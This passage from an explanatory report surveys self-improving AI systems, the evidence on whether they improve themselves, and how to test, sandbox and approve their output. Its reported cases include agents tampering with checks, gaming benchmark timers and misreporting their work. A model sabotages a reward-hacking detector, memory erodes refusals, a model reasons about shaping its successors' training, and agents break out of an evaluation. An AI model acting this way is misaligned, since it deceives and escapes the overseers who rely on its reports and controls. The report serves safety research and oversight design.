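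The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five general strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively. Every five steps, it also tries a new strategy on its best solution so far. It summarises its history instead of repeating it, which made the typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter. The same money could therefore pay for more attempts.

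One change added a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never altered a choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one case crashed. Part of the higher grade may come from this repair rather than from better research, though that wouldn't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

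Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. By the stricter definition in Liu and colleagues' formula, the eight-day run was self-improvement but not recursive, because Weco's human-built outer agent directed the revisions throughout and did not change.

### Changing the workflow and the weights in turn

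Each of these systems keeps the underlying model fixed, which limits what better scaffolding can achieve. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving a workflow and fine-tuning the model. Its method, MASS, uses one 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model to do the work, judge it and revise the workflow.

The workflow is a text that divides a task among several copies of the model. It specifies each copy's role, instructions and what it must report back, as well as the order in which the copies work. For a finance task, one copy might clean the data, another look for trading signals and a third test them on past prices. After each attempt, the model compares the result with the best so far and uses its own criticism to write the next workflow.

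The second stage trains the model to work this way without the workflow text. The model carries out each task 18 times under its best workflow, compares the results in pairs and ranks them. A program removes the workflow from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the top 15 records per task. The first cycle used 119 records from eight research tasks, and fine-tuning took about 19 hours on six processors. The updated model then starts a new search for workflows.

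The fine-tuning made the model more likely to delegate work successfully. Given only a task, the original model did so, using another copy of itself, in 1 of 110 runs. This rose to 48 runs after one cycle and 87 after two cycles.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the models' work on three research tasks left out of the fine-tuning. Excluding ties, they chose the first updated model's work over the original's in 53.9% of judgements, and the second's in 69.9%. On public benchmarks, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, and from 28.8% to 31.7% on ScienceAgentBench. It fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

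MASS alternates between its two kinds of change on a fixed schedule. In *RSIFlow* (2026), a managing agent chooses each time whether to update the model, the scaffold or the work the agent has produced. The managing agent also learns from the outcome of each attempt, which changes how it chooses.

### Rewriting training code and GPU kernels

A system can also work on the programs that train and run models. Recursive Superintelligence published its first results of this kind in June 2026 in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. The system pursues many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks whether apparent gains come from random variation or from gaming the score.

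| Benchmark | What the system had to improve | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Loss of a small language model after five minutes of training on one processor, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set loss | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 GPU kernels relative to an estimated hardware limit of 1 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

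The previous NanoChat record belonged to a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the problem. Before comparing results, Recursive removed some minor score gaming from the record solution and averaged its results over ten random seeds. Recursive's solution needed about 1.3 times less training time to reach the level of the first published overnight run.

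That search started from code that people had already optimised. In another run, the system started from a plain design and cut the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, also better than the public record. This shows that the system could assemble a competitive training program from a poor start. It may not have invented the techniques it used, since Recursive acknowledges that the models behind the system may already have known many of the public ones.

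The NanoGPT gain was 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%, but people had already worked hard on this benchmark. Slides from a company talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), list 83 earlier human records and describe Recursive's gain as similar to or larger than recent ones. Agents from other developers had also set records. METR (2026) credits four recent records to AI agents by April.

Recursive closed 18% of the gap to the estimated limit on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a graphics processor. Faster kernels could make a developer's own models cheaper to train and run.

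METR notes that one speedrun invention, the Muon optimiser, has been used to train large models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Prime Intellect, whose *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 autonomous runs on a related NanoGPT task, is less sure that such methods generally work at larger scale.

In these experiments, the system improved the training of other, much smaller models, not its own code or weights. Recursive would have to use such discoveries to build a better research system, and then show that the new system discovers more, to make the process recursive. In a talk, Socher (2026) himself distinguishes systems that truly improve themselves from short optimisation runs on NanoChat.

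### Whether any system has become better at improving itself

A higher task score doesn't show whether a system has become better at improving itself. Testing that requires comparing the old and new improvers on equal terms. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to this with a reduced version in which the original agent does all the editing. The full version, in which improved agents become editors, started from the same agent and scored higher after both had run for 80 cycles. But the original agent was deliberately basic and could only replace whole files. The result shows that a better coding agent is a better editor than a crude one, but not how far the process can go.

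*Hyperagents* tests the editing procedure more directly. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They held the editing code fixed for 50 rounds and measured

imp@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The researchers used a separate validation set to choose the best new agent, so a lucky selection doesn't inflate the test score. They also transferred the task-solving code and the editing code separately.

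| What the researchers transferred | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task-solving code only | 10 points |
| The editing code only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The editing code had therefore become much better at producing improvements, even on a task that was new to it. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the 62 points must come from fixing the format, which the original editing code usually failed to do in 50 rounds.

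The advantage also shrank over a longer search in which both groups could edit their editing code. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with transferred code scored 64%, while those starting from scratch scored 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers write that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

In its version, called the ignition test, Weco put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had produced it. Liu and colleagues reported almost identical final grades. The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, which might mean that the evolved agent searches faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Even a tie would be notable, since the evolved agent would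 have matched a human-built one at a job the loop had never selected it for.

For MASS, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows written by both the original and the once-updated model. The judges preferred the results of the updated model's workflows in 64% of comparisons. Better execution in the final comparison can't explain the difference, since the original model carried out both sets. However, the updated model had trained on eight of the 12 tasks, so it may partly have remembered what worked. It had also carried out and judged the attempts during its own search, so the 64% reflects its whole search process as well as its skill at writing workflows.

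MASS also comes closest to showing gains that grow from one update to the next. The second updated model beat the first in 60.8% of judgements, a wider margin than the first had over the original. Three test tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison measures the quality of the models' work, not how quickly each model improves the next.

At least one system has therefore become better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* provides the clearest evidence, because it isolated the editing code and showed that it helped on an unfamiliar task. That is one gain over a weak starting point, but recursive self-improvement requires a series of gains. A developer could test for this by taking the improver from several stages of one run, giving each the same starting system and budget, and comparing their gains on new tasks. If later improvers kept producing larger gains, the process would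 be recursive in the strict sense. Such a test would take a lot of computation. Weco's comparison of just two improvers took six runs of 50 steps, about three times as many steps as the eight-day run that produced the agent.

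## Testing whether the loop has changed the model's behaviour

The scores in these experiments measure ability, and a model's behaviour can get worse while those scores rise. One cause is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what its designers intended. Another is training data that passes on habits from the model that generated it, sometimes even when the data looks harmless. A developer who tracks only the loop's own score will miss both problems.

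### How cheating spreads through a loop

Suppose a model honestly attempts 99% of its programming problems and gets a quarter of those right. On the other 1% it uses a trick that always satisfies the verifier without solving the problem. The loop keeps every attempt that passes and trains the next version on them. If that version copies the mix of honest and dishonest attempts exactly, then

odds of cheating next round = odds now × (pass rate of cheating / pass rate of honest work)

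The ratio here is 1 to 0.25, so the odds of cheating quadruple in every round.

| Round | Attempts that cheat | Pass rate the verifier reports | Attempts that really solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 4% | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 14% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 54% | 15% |
| 4 | 72% | 79% | 7% |

In this example, the model's skill at honest work stays the same, but the model uses it less each round. In a real loop, honest skill usually improves, which slows the spread of cheating. Harder problems speed it up. If honest attempts passed only 5% of the time, the odds of cheating would rise twentyfold per round.

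Loops that rewrite code face the same pressure. If one proposed rewrite in 100 cheated and such rewrites were always accepted, while honest ones were accepted 7% of the time, the rate in Weco's AIDE², about one accepted rewrite in eight would be a cheat.

### What happened in self-improving systems

The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve an agent without this fault, and a program scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

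One agent reached a perfect score after only two changes to its code, but it did so by interfering with the check, against its instructions, and had not reduced the fault at all. The researchers could trace the score to a particular edit because the archive keeps every version. The runner-up scored 1.67 without cheating and was a partial remedy, but a loop that kept only the top scorer would have discarded it.

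Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents. They found that the agents cheated more often when it was left visible, but they don't say how much more often. They monitored the code changes in all their experiments and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports how often three of Weco's research agents cheated on KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics processors. The starting agent cheated 63% of the time, the agent that Weco's staff had tuned by hand 42%, and an evolved agent 34%. Nobody had instructed the outer loop to reduce cheating, but agents were graded on hidden data, so they gained nothing by gaming the visible scores.

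That is encouraging, but an agent that cheats a third of the time is still unreliable, and testing on hidden data misses any trick that also works on that data. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so a scaffold can change how often a model cheats even when the weights don't change. A developer who tests only the weights would miss this.

Much of a measured gain can disappear when people check it. In a July 2026 speedrun, Claude Fable 5 tried to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. It started from the fastest public program and had five runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The automatic timer showed an improvement of 22%. People then removed the changes in the best program that affected only the measurement, ran it 200 times, and found an improvement of 7.6%. That is about a third of the original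 figure, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different timing programs.

The remaining third was a real advance. It cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 with a technique that researchers already used on larger image collections but had not applied in this contest. The older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the measurement, though less persistently than Fable, and neither could improve on the record program.

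Fable's notes were of limited help to the people checking its work. It used the word "genuine" only for changes to the training method, which suggests that it distinguished them from its other changes, but it did not seem to classify the others as cheating. In one run, its final report took credit for methods that were already in the program it had been given. Much of the gaming began only after Fable had declared its work finished and the scaffold had told it to keep going, so a loop that never lets an agent stop may encourage gaming.

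Gaming can also distort comparisons between systems. If Recursive Superintelligence had not removed the gaming from the public NanoChat record, its own program would have had to beat a partly false score.

### How common it is, and two attempts to reduce it

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives the broadest measurement, covering thousands of runs by three leading models in five agent set-ups. The agents could see one set of tests, while a second set was kept hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the score on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. On ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the share was 46.8%.

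It also grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a weakness in the tests, and the easy legitimate improvements tend to come first.

These percentages include more than deliberate cheating, because a program that fits the visible tests by luck, or through over-tuning without intent to cheat, looks the same in this comparison. They therefore don't reliably indicate a model's intentions. They are still a good guide to how far a developer can trust a rising score, since the gain is worthless whether or not the cheating was deliberate.

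The same researchers tried having the agent criticise its own work, either at random moments or after a suspicious jump in the score. On KernelBench this cut hacking by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently reduce hacking, and in some settings hacking increased.

Weco got a better result by removing the opportunity for test data to leak into training. Slides published by AI Engineer describe its fraud-detection experiment, in which agents searched for better programs in two versions of the same codebase. The looser version allowed such leaks, and the best programs from 18 runs contained 13 of them. The stricter version kept test and training data separate by design, and another 18 runs produced no leaks.

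Eighteen clean runs don't prove that the stricter codebase is safe. Even if the agent cheated in 15% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cheating in 18. But the change took little effort and, unlike self-criticism, did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and other researchers at Anthropic found that reward hacking can change how a model behaves elsewhere, as well as spoiling its scores. They first trained a model on documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. They then ran reinforcement learning on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew could be exploited.

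At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its results on unrelated tests got worse. Without being trained to, it cooperated with fictional malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it also tried to make the detector less effective in 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the model's behaviour. After the researchers trained it on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

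One remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during reinforcement learning that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, while one that has permission to cheat does not.

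The experiment was designed to make cheating likely, so it shows what can follow from reward hacking but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in a normal training run. The remedy limits the side effects of cheating but leaves the cheating in place, so a self-training loop would keep collecting false solutions as training data until the developer fixed the verifier.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

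A developer can delete every dishonest solution from the training data and still pass on an unwanted trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed any response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

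They repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training on insecure code had unintentionally led to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. A model that only read the lists in its prompt did not pick up the teacher's trait, which suggests that the numbers contain no message a reader or filter could find.

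The trait usually passed on only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why, and a simple version takes two lines. Let both models start from the same weights, and let d be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J describe how the outputs change with the weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J d. One small training step of size η that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's, using squared error, changes the student's weights by

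Δ ≈ η Jᵀ J d

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ ≈ η‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for a student with a different starting point, because its J is different and d no longer describes how to get from it to the teacher. The proof covers only one small step, and the evidence that the effect can last for thousands of steps on sampled text comes from the owl experiment.

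Self-training meets the shared-base condition by design, but this doesn't mean that every round makes existing traits stronger. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own current output, the pushes from the different texts cancel on average:

average of ∇ log p(x) over texts x that the model writes = 0

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. The danger arises when the writer and the learner differ. In STaR, for example, an improved model wrote the solutions and the original GPT-J learned from them in each round. If the writer had acquired a bad habit along the way, restarting from clean weights would not necessarily have got rid of it. Filtering also upsets the balance, because the texts that pass may come disproportionately from one of the model's habits.

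To undo a bad round, the developer has to restore the earlier weights and also discard the data that the bad version wrote. Training the restored model on that data could bring the problem back, even if every answer in it is correct. Autodata was less exposed to this risk because the model that wrote the questions was unrelated to the model that learned from them.

### Safety lost while an agent improves

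In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether existing self-improving agents became less safe as their weights, memory, tools and workflows changed. They found problems with all four kinds of change. Models that had trained on their own data, including ones from Absolute Zero, generally did worse on safety tests than the models they started from.

Some of the largest changes in behaviour happened without any training. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of its own past work. The stored examples showed it completing task after task, and it seems to have continued this pattern with requests it should have refused. A simulated customer-service agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for after it had stored in memory that refunds earned good ratings.

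The evidence that self-training itself is the cause is weaker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse. To find out what a loop adds, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model for just as long on human-written data and compare the two. If refusals fall equally in both, the extra training is the cause, and the usual remedy of repeating some safety training afterwards may be enough.

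In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama-3.1-8B version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In their much-quoted example, the model is inventing a puzzle and writes that the aim is to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans".

One sample like this shows very little. The system had asked the model for a hard puzzle, so a stated aim of outsmarting the solver is close to what the task required. The sample doesn't show that the model would act against anyone. It also can't show that self-play caused the remark, because the original Llama might write such things just as often. Counting similar remarks in a few thousand attempts before and after training would settle this. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that such systems need more work on safety.

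### Reasoning about the next version

A model might also change its behaviour because it expects to shape its successor. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe what they call update-aware reasoning. While reading records of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered how its actions would affect later models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more likely in future. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

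In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals from being trained away, and act on them later. From reading many transcripts, they guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

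OpenAI has found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided an action because training might reinforce it, but at other times it took the action despite reasoning about this risk. Its reasoning about training also led it to add warnings to its work. In some cases it wrote requests for its output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward.

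A model has far more influence over its successor in a self-training loop than in ordinary training, so a preference about the next version could take effect in many more ways. No one has reported a model steering a self-training loop like this. Still, the two findings make it reasonable to check the loop's records for such reasoning, and requests to be left out of training would be easy to search for.

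### When model-written data improves behaviour

The same mechanism can work in a developer's favour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used model-written material to improve the conduct of older Claude models. They trained a model on examples of good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, which the training examples had not done. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

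The researchers also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. The model then scored better on that test but showed no such improvement in separate audits, much like a coding agent that passes only the visible tests.

This and the cases above suggest that where the data comes from matters less than how it is selected. Anthropic's researchers chose material for its effect on conduct and checked the result with tests that were not part of the training. A typical self-training loop selects for correct answers and leaves other behaviour to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that a system like theirs could improve its own safety if its score included safety, but they tried this in their tool-call experiment, and the system got its top score by cheating.

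### A test plan for each round

Before the loop starts, the developer has to decide which behaviours matter, such as cheating on tasks, complying with harmful requests, misreporting work or exceeding permissions, write tests for each, and run all the tests at least twice on the original model. The difference between two runs of the same model shows how much of any later change could be noise. The developer then repeats the tests, with the same settings, after every round.

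Evaluators need to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose the original refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful requests, and each round lowers the true rate by one point, to 85% after ten rounds. The margin of error for comparing two versions is about two points, so evaluators who compare each version only with the previous one will usually miss the fall. If they also compare it with the original, they will usually detect the fall by the third or fourth round.

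If the weights and the scaffold have both changed, four tests are necessary:

| Weights | Scaffold | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The starting point |
| New | Old | The effect of training |
| Old | New | The effect of the rewritten code, instructions and memory |
| New | New | Any effect that appears only in combination |

The third row would have caught the coding agent whose memory made it comply, and the second would not.

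Measuring rare behaviour requires large samples. If a model does something harmful in none of 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials of each version. If a developer can't run that many trials for every kind of behaviour, it makes sense to test fewer kinds thoroughly, starting with those that would do the most harm.

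The tests should also include kinds of task the loop doesn't practise. Anthropic did this when its agents worked on the problem of supervising stronger models. For judging chat responses, it trained on one pair of public data sets and tested on another. For checking code, it trained on easy and medium problems and included much harder ones in the tests. Behavioural tests can likewise add unfamiliar tools, longer tasks and situations in which the model acts as an agent. Agentic situations matter most, because the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment went on misbehaving in them.

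The testers should be independent of the people running the loop, and should not feed the questions or scores into it. Otherwise the tests become part of the loop. Models can grade most of the answers, but the grader should have a different base model from the model being tested, and people should check a sample of its grades. It also helps to reserve a second set of tests for the final version, because repeatedly reporting results gradually reveals what the first set contains.

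People should also read some of the solutions that the loop accepts. In the example at the start of this section, cheats make up 1% of all attempts but almost 4% of those the verifier accepts. Someone who reads 50 accepted solutions has an 86% chance of finding at least one cheat, assuming they recognise it. One round later, the chance is above 99.9%. Reading is slow, but 50 solutions per round is little work compared with a training run, and it would reveal the problem while 96% of the model's attempts were still honest.

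The greatest weakness of any such plan is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If a self-trained model scores the same after ten rounds, its behaviour may not have changed, or it may have become better at spotting tests. Records from ordinary work and from training itself are harder to dismiss as artificial, so they are worth examining too. Højmark and Newman recommend searching training attempts for update-aware reasoning, and testing throughout training instead of only at the end. Such a search works only while models write their reasoning down, which Pachocki expects to become less dependable.

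If a test shows a change for the worse, the developer needs to know what in the training favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested it on several models and training set-ups. The method could show, for instance, whether a model has started to misreport its work because the verifier rewards false reports or because misreporting happens to accompany something else the verifier rewards. In the first case the developer has to repair the verifier. In either case the developer should restart the loop from the last version that passed, without the data that later versions generated.

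## Deciding what the sandbox must hold and who approves the result

A behavioural test finds a problem only after the model has developed it. To limit the harm in the meantime, developers run a self-training loop in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. Once the loop produces something useful, someone has to decide whether the result can leave the sandbox.

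### What a sandbox limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading or changing anything outside certain folders | Changing anything inside them, including tests that someone left there |
| Network | Contacting other computers | Misusing any connection that the task needs |
| Credentials | Acting through accounts whose passwords the program doesn't have | Anything that the accounts it does have permit |
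| Computing power | Taking over other machines or running up a large bill | Spending the budget on something harmful |
| Time | Running indefinitely | Doing damage quickly |

A sandbox makes it safer to run and test the loop, but it doesn't make the product safe to release. Developers run the loop to get new code, training data or weights to use elsewhere, where the sandbox's limits don't apply. If an agent learns to delete old files whenever it runs short of space, it destroys only test files in the sandbox but could destroy customers' records after release. Training data can also carry an unwanted trait into another model, as the owl experiment showed.

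Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in a sandbox that strictly limited time and computing, restricted network access and prevented changes to the host machine. They never used the agents for real software work. The main paper describes the sandbox's limits but reports no attempt to break them. The lack of an escape could mean that the sandbox was strong or that Claude 3.5 Sonnet never tried to get out. Zhang and colleagues give the limited abilities of models at the time as one reason the work was safe, so the same sandbox would need new tests with a stronger model.

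Researchers have tested some of the other safeguards in self-modifying systems.

| Safeguard | System | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, time limits, limited network | Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers describe it but report no test |
| Monitoring of code changes | Darwin Gödel Machine | They found nothing harmful but don't report how much the monitoring would miss |
| Hidden scoring code | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents cheated less than when they could see the code, but the top scorer still cheated |
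| Archive of every version | Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers used it to trace the cheating to a particular edit |
| Separate test and training data | Weco's fraud-detection experiment | Leaks fell from 13 in 18 runs to none in 18 |

The best evidence is therefore for measures that protect the score, with much less for measures meant to contain the agent.

### What the model may edit

The developer first has to decide what the model may change. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the archive rules. In their ethics statement, however, they include "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests, in the scope of self-improvement without explaining whether the agents could alter them.

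To keep an agent from altering its tests, a developer should run them on a separate machine, which receives the finished change and returns only a score. Logs should also be on another machine, where the agent can add entries but not alter or delete them. Otherwise a faulty or dishonest agent could remove the evidence people need to find out what went wrong.

The agent should not control its own permissions either. It can ask for network access for its next version, but a person should decide whether to grant it. If the agent could approve its own requests, it could exempt itself from every other limit.

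Stopping rules are usually in the scaffold, which the agent can rewrite, so a reliable stop command has to work from outside the agent's code, by shutting down the machine or ending the process. It also has to reach every copy of the agent and any jobs it has scheduled. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest, but they leave this for future work. A developer can easily test a stop command by using it on a running loop and checking that everything stops.

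It makes sense to begin with changes that are easy to undo, so an agent might at first be allowed to edit only its instructions and tools. If those changes go well, it could later be allowed to change the training data, weights or training program. A change to the training program needs the closest review because it affects every later version.

### Reviewing a change and undoing it

Models can do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it enters the shared codebase. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But if bugs had increased in step with the eightfold rise in code per engineer, a reviewer that caught a third of them would still let through more than five times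 as many as before.

People can't review every change, so they should concentrate on those that could do the most harm. A change to the wording of one tool's instructions might need only automatic checks and occasional human review. A change that affects training, permissions or other users' data should need approval from a person who didn't request it. Anthropic (2026) lists similar controls that it planned in 2024 to protect its models from theft, including mandatory review of production code, approval by several people for access to weights, and permissions that expire. The company intended these rules for employees, but they would work just as well for agents.

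Each approved version needs a single label covering its code, weights, data, settings and permissions, because restoring the old weights while leaving the new scaffold in place could create a combination nobody has tested. To undo a release properly, the developer has to stop the running agents, restore the whole earlier version, cancel any credentials the newer version used, and find everything the newer version produced for later training. These steps still can't recall an email, a payment or a copy of the weights someone else has downloaded.

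A gradual release limits this kind of damage. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and the company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day. If the new version takes over all the work at once, it will make about 140 mistakes in two weeks. If it handles only 1% of the tasks for those two weeks, it will make one or two on average, and there is a 75% chance of seeing at least one before it takes over the rest. This works only if people can recognise the mistake, so it helps less against a fault that the model hides or one that becomes visible months later.

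### Who approves a release

The people who run the loop shouldn't approve its results alone, and the model certainly shouldn't. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

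All these people belong to companies that gain from a release. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It notes that the report on GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that such an outside evaluation is possible, although Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

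The approvers also need evidence the model couldn't have influenced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that analysts then consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

In a self-training programme, the most important release may be internal, because a model affects its successors as soon as a company uses it for research. Approval therefore has to come before internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

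### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have published thresholds at which self-improvement calls for stronger measures, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in the July 2026 version of its policy.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
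| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | Security research, full logging, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards and outside review |

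Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for AI that speeds up machine-learning research and AI that automates it.

Anthropic explains what it means by a doubled rate with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and better methods make it three times as effective. Together they give

3 × 3 = 9

times as much effective compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives

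9 × 9 = 81

times as much. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. Its example is a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same jump would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. By Anthropic's arithmetic, fitting five years of progress into one would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before its measured pace reached OpenAI's.

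A superhuman research agent would also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, but the framework doesn't define "superhuman" precisely. Anthropic already calls Claude superhuman at speeding up small training programs, though people there still choose the research problems. OpenAI's definition should be clearer, because reaching the threshold would require the company to stop work.

The July break-in led to a similar argument about OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quotes one expert who thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works. Both could be right, because a threshold can be too vague to determine whether a model has crossed it, even after a serious incident.

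### Anthropic's announcement in November

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a stock market filing by Anthropic. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it stated that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

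A day earlier, Anthropic had released a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The report is compatible with the other statement, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a particular model.

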